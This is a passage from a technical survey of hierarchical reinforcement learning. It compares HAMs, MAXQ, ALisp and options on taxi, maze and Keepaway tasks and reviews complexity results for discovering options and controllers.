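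Bai and Russell compared the HAM learners with an options learner from earlier work on Keepaway. The options learner learned when to hold the ball and when to pass, but a keeper without the ball followed a hand-written routine, GetOpen, that moved it into free space. In the original version, each keeper learned separately. Bai and Russell added a version in which the keepers shared their values and choices, which did much better than the original. The HAM learners didn't have GetOpen and had to learn where to stand by choosing among directions.

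*Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway* reports that the shared options learner was ahead of the plain HAMQ-learner for about the first 15 hours of simulated time (540,000 steps of play), after which the HAMQ-learner overtook it. HAMQ-INT performed best. Bai, Russell and Chen think this is because it has fewer values to learn and because one stored rule applies to any number of game situations.

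GetOpen explains this pattern better than any general property of hierarchies does. It gave the options learner competent behavior for players without the ball from the start, but that behavior could never improve. The HAM learners started with less built in and had more room to improve. Every learner used hand-written skills such as intercepting and passing, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those skills helped.

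In Bai and Russell's taxi experiments, averaged over 400 runs, HAMQ-learning beat MAXQ early in training, and HAMQ-INT clearly beat HAMQ-learning. Here too, some of the early lead came from the programmer. The HAM's routines already had the taxi drive to the passenger before attempting a pickup, while the MAXQ learners had to discover that order.

### Where the speed comes from

A program can make learning faster by leaving fewer decisions, making exploration more purposeful, shortening the chain of updates between a decision and its reward, or containing part of the answer. Most HAM experiments mix all four. The maze results partly separate them. A planner with a complete model doesn't explore, so the drop in its computation time from 4,544 seconds to 185 must come from the smaller decision problem. The learner also gained from better exploration, because it went down whole hallways from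 the start, but there is no way to work out how much, since the planning experiment counts seconds of computation and the learning experiment counts steps in the maze.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, ran experiments to test these explanations separately. Their learners were neural networks rather than hand-written machines, and controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze or push blocks around. In the best hierarchical learner, an upper level picked a new target position every ten steps and a lower level learned the joint movements to get there. This learner did well on tasks where flat learners made almost no progress.

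They first varied how many steps each upper-level decision lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. For training, any length above one step was enough, and longer decisions brought no consistent gain. During collection, longer decisions helped the robot on three of the four tasks. Neither effect was large enough to explain the gap between the hierarchical and flat learners.

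In a more telling test, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow agent", a flat learner that learns from the experience of a hierarchical one. It benefits from the hierarchy's exploration but has no hierarchy itself. On three of the four tasks, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent, as long as each update used the rewards from several consecutive steps, with three steps working best. They also gave flat learners two simpler exploration methods modelled on hierarchy, and these learners became competitive too. They conclude that most of the hierarchy's benefit on these tasks came from exploration.

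They found some precedent in 2008 experiments by Jong and colleagues, who studied options on small grid tasks. Exploration was a main benefit there too, but only when someone had designed the options with a great deal of knowledge of the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, and a flat agent with replay did equally well.

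Neither set of experiments tested HAMs, which, unlike the hierarchies of Nachum and colleagues, permanently remove choices from the agent. Still, the results raise the question of how much of the HAMQ-learner's advantage in the maze came from the way it explored. The flat learner explored by single random moves. If a flat learner had trained on the steps that the HAMQ-learner took, the gap might have been much smaller than 33 to 1, but Parr and Russell didn't run that comparison.

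Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchical learners also do well in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never explores. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) examines why. On one maze task for a four-legged robot, a leading hierarchical method succeeded 90% of the time and a comparable flat method 16%. Both methods learned their values from single-step updates, so the multi-step rewards that had mattered to the shadow agent don't explain the gap either.

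A hierarchy helps partly because distant goals make it hard to tell good actions from bad ones. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, one step of progress changes the value by about 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away, but by only about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. A neural network's errors can easily hide a difference that small. A hierarchical agent avoids this problem because its lower level aims only at nearby subgoals.

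Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by training a flat policy, using subgoals to help judge its actions. Success rose from 16% to 55%, still well short of 90%. They attribute the remaining gap to the recorded behaviour in the data, which has many good examples of how to reach a place a few steps ahead but very few of how to reach any particular distant one. The lower level of the hierarchy trains on the short-range examples.

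They then built a flat learner that has both advantages. It first trains a policy for nearby goals, then trains a second policy for distant goals to imitate the first, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to its destination. Across 20 datasets, the flat policy matched or beat all the hierarchical and flat methods they compared it with, and it was the only one to achieve more than trivial success in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid. The method takes its subgoals from the recorded behaviour, so it doesn't train an upper level to propose them. In these tasks, the agent could get the training it needed on nearby goals without a hierarchy.

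In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) analyze mathematically which kinds of tasks benefit from hierarchy. They divide the states of an MDP into blocks, such as the rooms of a building. A block's exits are the states outside it that the agent can reach in one step from inside it. Two blocks are equivalent if they have the same layout, transition probabilities and rewards.

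Their measure of learning is regret, the total reward that an agent loses during training because it doesn't yet know the best policy. For a learner that repeatedly samples a plausible model of the world, plans with it and updates it, an earlier theorem gives an upper limit on regret that grows with

H^(3/2) |S| √(|A| T)

where H is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and T the number of episodes. If the learner knows the blocks in advance, and which of them are equivalent, the limit instead grows with

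H^(3/2) M √(K |A| T)

Here M is the number of states in the largest block, including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of block. The saving comes from replacing |S| with M√K.

In a building with 100 identical rooms, each with 25 squares and four exits, |S| is 2,500, M is 29 and K is 1, so the limit on regret is about 86 times lower. If all the rooms are different, K is 100 and M√K is 290, so the limit is still almost nine times lower. The remaining gain comes from telling the learner that a single step can never take it far. These are limits on the worst case, so actual learners may gain more or less.

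Wen and colleagues derive a similar result for planning. Their planner solves each kind of room once for each of several assumptions about the exits' values, then plans a route from exit to exit. With four actions and four such assumptions, by their formula, this takes about 1/38 of the computation needed to plan over every square in the example building, but the resulting policy may be slightly worse than optimal. Nearly all of the remaining computation comes from the 400 exits, so the method would save little in an open-plan building where every square borders another block.

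The large savings in this theory depend on repetition, which plain HAMQ-learning can't exploit because it learns separate values for each square the robot can occupy. To apply what it learned in one hallway to a hundred identical ones, the agent would need a form of state abstraction that ignores which hallway it is in.

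## What the fixed structure costs in performance

If a partial program rules out the best policy, training cannot find it. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent has to cross a two-dimensional space to a goal, and it has seven hand-written controllers, each of which takes it straight to one landmark. If the agent always runs a controller to its end, its best route takes 600 steps, compared with 425 with no restrictions. It takes the extra 175 steps because it has to reach each landmark before it can turn towards the next.

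The fixed structure may also not reduce performance at all, as in the ordinary taxi task, where the order written into the program is the right one. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper on neural-network learners, treats the performance loss as the gap between the optimal policy that has to act through the given lower-level behaviours and the optimal policy without that restriction. It also derives a training objective that keeps this gap small when the lower level is learned, but someone who writes the lower level by hand has to rely on judgement.

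### Two weaker standards

The fixed structure may exclude the best overall policy, so researchers use two weaker standards. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the structure earns more reward. HAMQ-learning converges to such a policy. A policy is recursively optimal if its behavior within each subtask is optimal for that subtask's own goal, given the behavior of the subtasks below it and regardless of the task that called it.

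Dietterich's MAXQ aims for recursive optimality. The programmer defines each subtask by three things:

- a termination predicate, a test that says in which states the subtask is over;
- a set of actions, which may be primitive actions or other subtasks;
- a pseudo-reward for each state in which the subtask can end, which says how desirable that ending is.

Unlike a HAM, a MAXQ subtask contains no partial policy, so the agent may choose any of the subtask's actions at any time until the subtask ends. Pseudo-rewards are used only for training and are not part of the reward the agent receives, so the learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two sets of estimates. One includes the pseudo-rewards and guides choices inside the subtask. The other excludes them, and the calling subtask uses it to calculate the subtask's value. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal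 policy.

### The two doors

An example from Dietterich shows how the two standards can differ. A robot starts somewhere in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. An upper door and a lower door connect the rooms. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The programmer defines two subtasks. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches the goal. Both doors lead out of the left room, so the programmer gives both a pseudo-reward of 0.

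The goal is near the top of the right-hand room. Once through the upper exit, the robot needs two more moves, so that exit has a value of −2. The lower exit has a value of −6. Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one.

| Door | Reward until the robot leaves the room | Reward from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| Upper | −4 | −2 | −6 |

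Leaving by the upper door takes two fewer moves in total. But the agent learns Exit from the first column alone, where the lower door is better because it is nearer, so it takes that door every time. The hierarchy allows a policy that always leaves by the upper door, so the loss comes from the local goal used to evaluate Exit, which treats the two doors as equal.

Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 fixes this. The agent then compares −6 with −8 and picks the upper door. In general, if the programmer supplies the correct exit values and every primitive action is available inside the subtask, the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal. But the exit values are part of what the agent was supposed to learn, and they change with the task. For example, if the goal moved to the bottom of the right-hand room, the lower door would become the better one.

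Dean and Lin proposed a way to find these values in 1995. Their algorithm starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the solution to improve the guesses, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it solves the whole hierarchy again in each round, so it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Dietterich suggested a version that needs less computation, updating a pseudo-reward each time a subtask ends, but didn't test it. In his experiments, goal states had a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other endings had a large penalty such as −100.

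Bad pseudo-rewards can reduce performance without limit. In the journal version of the paper, Dietterich (2000) puts a penalty of −L, where L can be arbitrarily large, on the square just before the upper door, so the robot should leave by the lower one. If the programmer gives the lower door a pseudo-reward of −10L, the robot learns to use the upper door and incurs the penalty.

Ties are a subtler problem. A robot that is equally far from both doors has two equally good policies for Exit, but one requires four more moves afterwards. MAXQ-Q breaks ties using a fixed order of actions, so the result depends on which action the programmer listed first.

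### What a subtask can ignore

In return for these risks, MAXQ lets the agent ignore most of the environment state most of the time. This is called state abstraction, and it means leaving out the parts of the state that don't matter to a subtask. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is.

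MAXQ makes room for this by splitting each Q-value in two:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s is the state and a is the action or subtask the agent chooses. V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects from the end of a until the end of i. If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) can be split again in the same way.

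Suppose the taxi is one square south of Red, where the passenger is waiting to go to Blue. The agent moves North, for a reward of −1. That completes Navigate(Red), so its completion value is 0. Get still requires a Pickup, which adds −1. Root then requires a delivery, which takes eight actions at −1 each and earns 20, adding 12. The value of the state is therefore −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

Each of these numbers depends on only a few facts. The best direction inside Navigate depends on the taxi's square and its target, but not on the passenger's location or destination. Every move earns −1 wherever the taxi is. Get always ends with the taxi on the passenger's square, so the value of what follows doesn't depend on where the taxi started. When Put ends, the whole task ends, so there is no later reward to estimate.

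| Values the agent stores | Without state abstraction | With state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the four moves | 2,000 | 4 |
| Rewards for Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

A flat learner needs a table of 3,000 values for the same task. The hierarchy alone requires a table more than four times as large, but adding state abstraction reduces it to just over a fifth of the flat table's size. The agent also learns to navigate only once and uses the same values for fetching and delivering.

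A hierarchically optimal learner can't usually take these shortcuts. To choose the right door, the agent needs to know where the goal is while it is still in the left-hand room. Suppose that room has 50 squares and the goal could be on any of 20 squares next door. With three actions, a learner that ignores the goal needs 150 values for Exit, and a learner that takes it into account needs 3,000. The larger table gives the best policy for each goal, while the smaller one gives a single policy that works reasonably well for all of them. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012), which describes a method that fixes low-level policies before solving the levels above, notes that people generally consider recursive optimality more scalable for this reason. Hengst's *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL* goes further and uses approximations, arguing that the savings in time and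 memory may be worth the loss in performance.

Discounting limits state abstraction, because the value of what follows Get then depends on how many steps Get took, and therefore on where the taxi started. Rewards can limit it too. If the taxi has a fuel tank and receives a reward of −20 for running out of fuel, the agent has to track the fuel level inside Navigate, because the penalty arrives there. It would make more sense to handle fuel in Root, which chooses whether to refuel or fetch the passenger. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to divide the reward by hand and assign the fuel penalty to Root.

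### A passenger who changes destination

Dietterich tested the trade-off on a task designed so that the hierarchy cannot express the best policy. In the fickle taxi task, a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. The best response is to head for the new destination at once, but an agent that has called Navigate with the old destination has to finish that drive before it can call Navigate with the new one.

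Averaged over 100 runs, every version of MAXQ started out better than the flat learner, because it never tried to pick up or put down a passenger in the middle of a drive. Without state abstraction, MAXQ had so many values to learn that the flat learner overtook it. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps, and the flat learner took roughly twice as long to get there. The flat learner then kept improving until it reached the true optimum, while MAXQ did not improve further.

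Here the recursively optimal policy performed as well as the hierarchically optimal one, so the local goals did not reduce performance. All of the remaining gap came from requiring each subtask to run to its end, and a HAM with the same routines would have had the same problem.

### A maze in which nothing is irrelevant

Dietterich rebuilt Parr and Russell's program for navigating a maze of hallways in MAXQ and found almost no opportunities for state abstraction, because the robot's position matters to every subtask.

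The HAM was also awkward to translate into MAXQ. In the HAM, a robot that backs off from an obstacle takes one step back and five steps sideways, whether or not the moves succeed, and the machine counts the steps with its internal states. A MAXQ subtask has no internal states and can end only when something in the world has changed. Dietterich therefore had to write a subtask whose goal was to get at least one square back and three squares to the side. Testing for that goal requires the robot's starting position as a parameter, so the subtask has a separate set of values for each starting position.

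After training, the MAXQ learner stored 52,043 values. A flat learner needs fewer than 16,704, and Parr reported 4,300 for the HAM. Despite storing more values, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than the flat learner, but Dietterich couldn't tell whether it had reached even a recursively optimal policy. He wrote a policy by hand that used the context of each call, judged it to be better than any recursively optimal policy, and expected HAMQ-learning to match or slightly beat it. In this maze, the HAM therefore needed less memory than MAXQ and was expected to reach a better final policy. MAXQ's advantage depends on the task having information that the learner can ignore.

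### Splitting the value into three parts

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to combine both benefits in ALisp. They tested their methods on two versions of the taxi task and reported faster learning, better policies, and skills that carried over from one version to the other.

ALisp adds a third part to MAXQ's two:

Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

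As before, ω is the joint state of environment and program, and u is the choice. Qr is the reward the agent expects while u runs, Qc is the expected reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Qe, the exit value, is the expected reward after that. For the robot with the two doors, these values are −1, −1 and −6 for a first move towards the lower exit, and −1, −3 and −2 for a first move towards the upper exit. MAXQ compares only Qr + Qc, which is −2 for the lower exit and −4 for the upper, so it chooses the lower exit. Adding Qe makes the totals −8 and −6, so the agent correctly chooses the upper exit.

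Each part can have its own state abstraction. When the taxi is choosing a direction, Qr is the same for every move, and Qc depends only on the taxi's position and its target. Qe is more difficult because it covers the rest of the current trip and every later passenger. It may depend on almost every fact about the world, and the number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of these facts. Marthi and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, since an agent may behave badly if it ignores Qe but may learn very slowly if it doesn't.

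Their answer is to avoid learning Qe directly. The agent learns where a subroutine is likely to end, and looks up what those endings are worth:

Qe(ω, u) = Σ Pe(ω′ | ω, u) V(ω′)

The sum is over the states ω′ in which the subroutine could end. Pe is the probability of ending in ω′ after choice u, and V(ω′) is the value of continuing from there. The agent can calculate V(ω′) from the Qr and Qc values of the calling routine, plus that routine's own exit value, which it calculates in the same way. This continues up the stack to the top-level routine, which nothing follows.

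In the two-door example, the agent would calculate the values −2 and −6 in the calling routine and pass them to Exit. A MAXQ programmer has to guess these values as pseudo-rewards. Inside Exit, the agent would then only have to learn which moves lead to which door, and that doesn't depend on where the goal is.

Exit probabilities are often simple. Navigate always ends with the taxi at its target, whichever direction it sets off in, so the exit value is the same for every direction and the agent can leave it out when comparing them. The agent does need the exit value when choosing a passenger, because that choice determines where the taxi will be at the end of the trip.

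Marthi and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid with two passengers, averaging over ten runs. To their surprise, it learned slightly faster than a learner that estimated Qe directly, even though neither used state abstraction for the part that differed. A recursively optimal learner settled on a slightly worse policy because it ignored the time the taxi would lose returning from remote places, and so took generous passengers there too readily.

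They then added traffic, which changes each time the taxi serves a passenger and triggers a toll when it is heavy. Traffic affects future rewards, but the agent's choice of passenger doesn't affect traffic, so future tolls lower the value of every choice by the same amount and the agent can ignore them. The learner learned as quickly as it had without traffic when it used this fact, but otherwise it learned to navigate and had trouble learning which passenger to choose. In general, an agent needs to consider only the variables that the subroutine affects and that matter to the calling routine.

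If traffic changes at every time step, the rule doesn't help, because a longer trip ends in different traffic. But the choice of passenger affects the traffic the taxi meets afterward only through how long the trip takes, so the agent can learn trip times separately from how traffic changes over time. In the experiment, this made learning much faster.

Marthi and colleagues illustrate a limit of the method with a taxi that reaches a fork halfway through a drive. One road is slow and safe, while the other is fast but runs past cliffs and is worth the risk only if traffic is building up and a toll is likely. The choice at the fork depends on traffic, so the length of the drive does too. They found no exact way to keep the exit probabilities compact in such cases, and suggest approximations. The programmer also has to tell the learner which variables are connected, so the method doesn't remove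 all the manual work that guessing pseudo-rewards required.

### Subtasks that end in the wrong place

The losses so far arise even when the programmer makes no mistake, but Dietterich found that mistakes were also easy to make. Suppose the robot in the two-room example can also move west, and the programmer writes the subtask for the right-hand room in the same style as Exit, so that it succeeds if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. Exit then sends it through a door again, and the loop repeats forever even though each subtask succeeds by its own definition. Counting only the goal as success fixes this, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

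A similar problem came up in the maze. The subtask for getting to the end of a hallway must require the robot to arrive at a different intersection from the one it left. Otherwise the quickest way to finish is to take one step back. The HAM doesn't need this condition because its learner evaluates every choice by its effect on total reward, and going back to the start of a hallway brings the robot no closer to the goal. Using total reward avoids the problems caused by badly chosen local goals, but a badly chosen overall reward can still produce bad behavior, as when the robot learned to linger in the mail room.

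### Leaving the hierarchy while it runs

An agent can learn with a hierarchy and then stop following it strictly. The mildest way is to interrupt the current subroutine at any step where choosing afresh has a higher value than continuing. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes a policy worse from any starting state, and makes it strictly better from any state where there is some chance of an interruption.

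In their landmark task, interruption cut the route from 600 steps to 474, recovering almost three-quarters of the loss. The agent heads for each landmark but turns towards the next before it arrives. The saving was proportionally larger in a task where the agent has to push a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings the mass to a stop at 1, and another brings it to a stop at 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. If each controller has to finish, the mass almost stops halfway and the trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 when controllers can be interrupted.

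The comparison takes little computation, but the agent needs accurate values for states in the middle of an option. It normally makes no decisions in those states, so it would have no reason to learn their values.

Dietterich's version goes further by making the agent choose again after every action. The agent searches all paths down the hierarchy from Root and takes the first action of the path with the highest value. In the fickle taxi task, this agent can turn round as soon as the passenger changes destination, and it reached the true optimum.

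The timing of the switch to greedy execution matters a great deal. During ordinary training, Put begins where the passenger got in, so the agent tries Putdown mostly at the four marked squares and learns little about it anywhere else. If the agent switches at the end of training, it does badly because it relies on those poor estimates. It can't be greedy from the start either, because the upper levels learn from subtasks that run to completion. Dietterich therefore let subtasks run for up to 500 steps at first and cut the limit by 10 after each trial, making the agent fully greedy after 50 trials. Performance dipped as the agent entered unfamiliar states, then recovered, and the agent reached the hierarchically optimal level sooner than one that always followed the hierarchy.

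Greedy execution doesn't always reach the optimum, because the agent's values are still based on following the hierarchy from the next step on. Dietterich also tested greedy execution on a ten-by-ten maze, designed by Leslie Kaelbling, in which the agent navigates by 12 landmarks. In one example, the agent estimates a trip at 18 moves by way of landmarks, although the shortest path takes 10. With errors of that size, the agent can still pick the wrong direction. Greedy execution shortened trips by about one move on average, and a flat learner's trips were about one move shorter still.

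HAMs are harder to run this way because the agent would need Parr's second learning process to estimate values away from the choice points.

In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish two losses that earlier work tends to conflate. One comes from committing to subtasks while the agent is running, and the other from learning a policy on the assumption that the agent will commit. They give conditions under which reconsidering the subtask at every step is optimal, with the other parts of the hierarchy held fixed. An agent can also use different commitment rules for exploration, learning targets, and deployment. It might commit to long subtasks while exploring, for example, but not when deployed. In their experiments, changing how the agent ran and changing its learning targets each brought gains that the other didn't.

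The most direct remedy is to make every primitive action available in every state, alongside the longer options. SMDP Q-learning then converges to the best policy overall, but the agent has more choices to try in each state. Dietterich points out that it also becomes hard to prove anything about how much the longer options help, and they may even slow learning down. Sutton and colleagues compared learners with only hallway options, only single moves, and both in a four-room grid with the goal in the middle of a room. The learner with only hallway options found the goal quickly at first but did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways. The learner with both avoided that problem, but its lead over the learner with only single moves was smaller than when the goal was in a hallway. The equivalent in a HAM is to offer every action on every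 square, which gives up the reduction in choice points.

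## Why learning the structure is harder than learning within it

Interrupting subroutines or adding primitive actions loosens a hand-written structure. A more ambitious remedy lets the agent change the structure itself by adding machine states, redirecting transitions or creating new subroutines. This is much harder than learning to make the choices the structure leaves open.

When the program is fixed, the agent can improve its choices one at a time, because each choice has a value given the current state. Suppose backing off from a particular obstacle has a higher value than following the wall. If the agent switches to backing off there, the new completion of the program is better at that choice point and no worse at any other. If no single switch would raise the value of any choice point, the agent already has the best completion.

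The agent can't look up the value of an edit to its program. Suppose a programmer changes the eastward hallway machine so that it also stops at doorways. The doorways become new choice points, and the agent has no values for them. The value it learned for going east is also outdated, because the robot may no longer continue to the next intersection. Each update uses the value of the next choice point, so outdated values also affect choices earlier on the route. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (Wan and Sutton, 2022) describes the same problem for options. Every time an option changes, the planner needs a new model of its outcomes and then has to plan again.

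Testing one edit can therefore take about as much experience as learning the task from the beginning. In Parr and Russell's maze, the experience that the flat learner needed would be enough for only 33 runs of the HAMQ-learner.

### The number of possible machines

Even a small machine has far more than 33 variants. Suppose a machine has four states, and each state executes one of four actions. After the action, the robot's sensors give one of eight readings, and the current state and the reading determine the next state. The machine always starts in the same state and leaves nothing open for learning.

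There are 4⁴ ways to assign one of four actions to each of the four states. Each of the 4 × 8 = 32 transitions has four possible destinations, which gives 4³² combinations. The total is 4⁴ × 4³², or about 4.7 × 10²¹ machines. Adding a fifth state raises it to 4⁵ × 5⁴⁰, or about 9.3 × 10³⁰, roughly two billion times as many.

Many of these machines behave identically. Swapping the names of the three states other than the start state changes nothing, so most machines appear six times in the count. In 4³² of the machines (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), all four states execute "move north", so the robot moves north forever whatever the transitions are. Others differ only in states they never enter or in their responses to readings that never occur.

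A search over a huge number of distinct behaviours isn't necessarily hard. The program for the Deliver-Patrol task has 7,816 choice points with about two options each. If each had exactly two, there would be 2⁷⁸¹⁶ ways to complete the program, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Q-learning is still practical here because it learns about 15,800 separate values instead of comparing complete programs.

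### When single edits don't help

Machines generally can't be compared piece by piece in this way. Suppose a robot comes to two forks that look identical to its sensors, and has to turn left at the first and right at the second. Its machine has two states, A and B, and the robot turns left in both. The machine starts in A and always stays there.

Suppose a robot must turn left at the first fork and right at the second to reach its goal. Its machine has two states, A and B, which both turn left, and it starts in A and stays there. Changing B's action to a right turn has no effect, because the machine never enters B. Sending the machine from A to B after the first fork has no effect either, because B also turns left. Changing A's action makes the robot go wrong at the first fork. The robot reaches its goal only if B's action and A's transition change together, so an algorithm that tests single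 edits would find no improvement.

An edit to one of the machine's transitions applies wherever the same sensor reading occurs, so it may help in some places and do harm in others. A HAM with a choice state at forks would avoid this difficulty, because the agent could learn a different turn for each fork.

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (1999), Meuleau, Kim and colleagues showed that finding the best state machine of a given size is NP-hard in partially observable MDPs, where the agent receives observations instead of the complete state. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe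 that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

The machine's memory is only part of the difficulty. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) point out that a controller with k memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger environment, whose states pair each original state with a memory state, much as a HAM is combined with its environment. Finding the best memoryless policy is already NP-hard when the agent has to act on observations alone. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the problem is still NP-hard for controllers that may randomise.

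Such searches can still succeed on moderate problems. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (1999), a companion to the paper by Meuleau and colleagues, reports that their search methods could handle environments with up to 1,000 states in reasonable time. The methods were more sensitive to the machine's size than to the environment's. For searches that became too slow, Meuleau and colleagues recommended restricting the form of the machine in advance, as a HAM programmer does.

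### Choosing the fewest shortcuts

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, asked which options would let a planner finish soonest. Their planner uses value iteration, the kind of repeated sweep that Sutton and colleagues ran on their four-room grid. If outcomes are certain, correct values spread from the goal by one action or option per sweep. An option that runs from a distant state straight to the goal therefore gives that state its correct value in the first sweep, and its neighbours can use that value in the second.

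To make the question precise, they consider only point options, which start in exactly one state and end in exactly one state. Adding a point option is like adding a shortcut to a map. The problem is then:

- Given an MDP, a set of starting values, a permitted error and a number ℓ, find the smallest set of point options with which value iteration brings every value within the permitted error in at most ℓ sweeps.

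The reverse problem is to minimise the number of sweeps when the planner may have at most k options. Both problems are NP-hard, even when every action is deterministic. This hardness comes from choosing the options alone, because each option's model is assumed to be given and the computation needed to produce it is not counted.

The proof converts another NP-hard problem, set cover, into a question about options. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k groups from a given list together include every item in a collection. For example, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} together cover the items 1 to 5.

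Jinnai and colleagues build a map with one state for each item, one for each group, a copy of each group state, and a goal. An agent can go from an item to any group that contains it, then to the group's copy, and then to the goal. Every item is therefore three steps from the goal, but the planner has only two sweeps. A shortcut from group {1, 2, 3} to the goal brings items 1, 2 and 3 within two steps, and a shortcut from {3, 4, 5} does the same for items 3, 4 and 5, so these two options are enough.

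A shortcut that starts at an item helps only that item, and a shortcut from a group containing the item would do at least as well. So k options are enough exactly when k groups cover all the items, and a fast way to choose options would also solve set cover quickly.

Jinnai and colleagues also show limits on how close an algorithm can get to the smallest set of options needed. In the table, n is the number of states, c is a constant, and δ can be any number above 0.

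| Version of the problem | Guarantee that no polynomial-time algorithm can give | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Point options, certain outcomes | A set at most c ln n times the smallest size | P ≠ NP |
| Point options, random outcomes | A set at most 2^((log n)^(1−δ)) times the smallest size | Some NP problems take more than quasi-polynomial time |
| Options from a supplied list, even with certain outcomes | The same as for random outcomes | The same as for random outcomes |

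Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The assumption in the last two rows is stronger than P ≠ NP, but also standard. As δ approaches 0, the factor in those rows approaches n, and an algorithm can achieve a factor of about n just by returning every candidate option. When outcomes are certain, a polynomial-time algorithm from Jinnai and colleagues does much better, staying within a factor proportional to log n, which is about as good as the first row allows.

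They also show why greedily adding the best option at each stage can fail. In one example, two branches of two states each meet at a junction two steps from the goal. Without options, the planner needs four sweeps. The best single shortcut starts at the junction and reduces this to three. The best pair starts at the last state of each branch and reduces it to two. If the planner keeps the junction shortcut, adding a second cannot reduce the number of sweeps below three. In other cases, the greedy method gives no improvement.

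These theorems concern options, not state machines in general. But a HAM can offer options alongside primitive actions, so anyone searching for a good HAM by this standard would face the same choice.

### Many goals, or a goal the agent has yet to find

In *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time*, Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris (2025) consider an agent that may have to travel between any two states, which is a broader case than planning for one fixed goal. They look for the k point options that most reduce the average distance between all pairs of states, and connect this to an NP-hard problem about siting warehouses. In that problem, a company picks a fixed number of sites to minimize a total, to which each city adds either its distance from the site that serves it or a penalty if it is left out. In the version with options, the sites are hub states that the options link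 together, and the penalty corresponds to travelling between two states without using a hub.

The algorithm returns at most 2k − 1 options, and the average distance is at most 4α times the best that k options could achieve, where α measures how close the method used for the warehouse problem comes to the best solution. Methods with α below 2 exist, so the algorithm can guarantee an average distance less than eight times the best for k options. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of states.

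Ivanov and colleagues credit an earlier paper, Brunskill and Li's *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014), with also finding option discovery NP-hard, although Jinnai and colleagues had described their result as the first of its kind. Brunskill and Li judged options by how much experience an agent needs over a lifetime of tasks.

Before an agent has found any reward, the problem is instead to find options that help it explore. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, model the agent's early behaviour as a random walk and look for options that reduce the cover time, the expected number of steps until the walk has visited every state. Researchers think finding the best such options is NP-hard, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. Adding a shortcut can increase the cover time, an effect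 known as Braess's paradox.

Jinnai, Park and colleagues therefore use algebraic connectivity, a measure of how tightly connected the map is. As it rises, an upper limit on the cover time falls. Finding the set of shortcuts that raises it most is itself NP-hard, so their algorithm repeatedly links the two states that are farthest apart by a related measure. In a four-room grid, eight options reduced the cover time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0, a fall of 39%. Algebraic connectivity rose from 0.023 to 0.065, which lowers the upper limit by about 65%. An algorithm that optimises a substitute measure may therefore improve the original target much less.

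### Hard in the worst case, but perhaps not in a building

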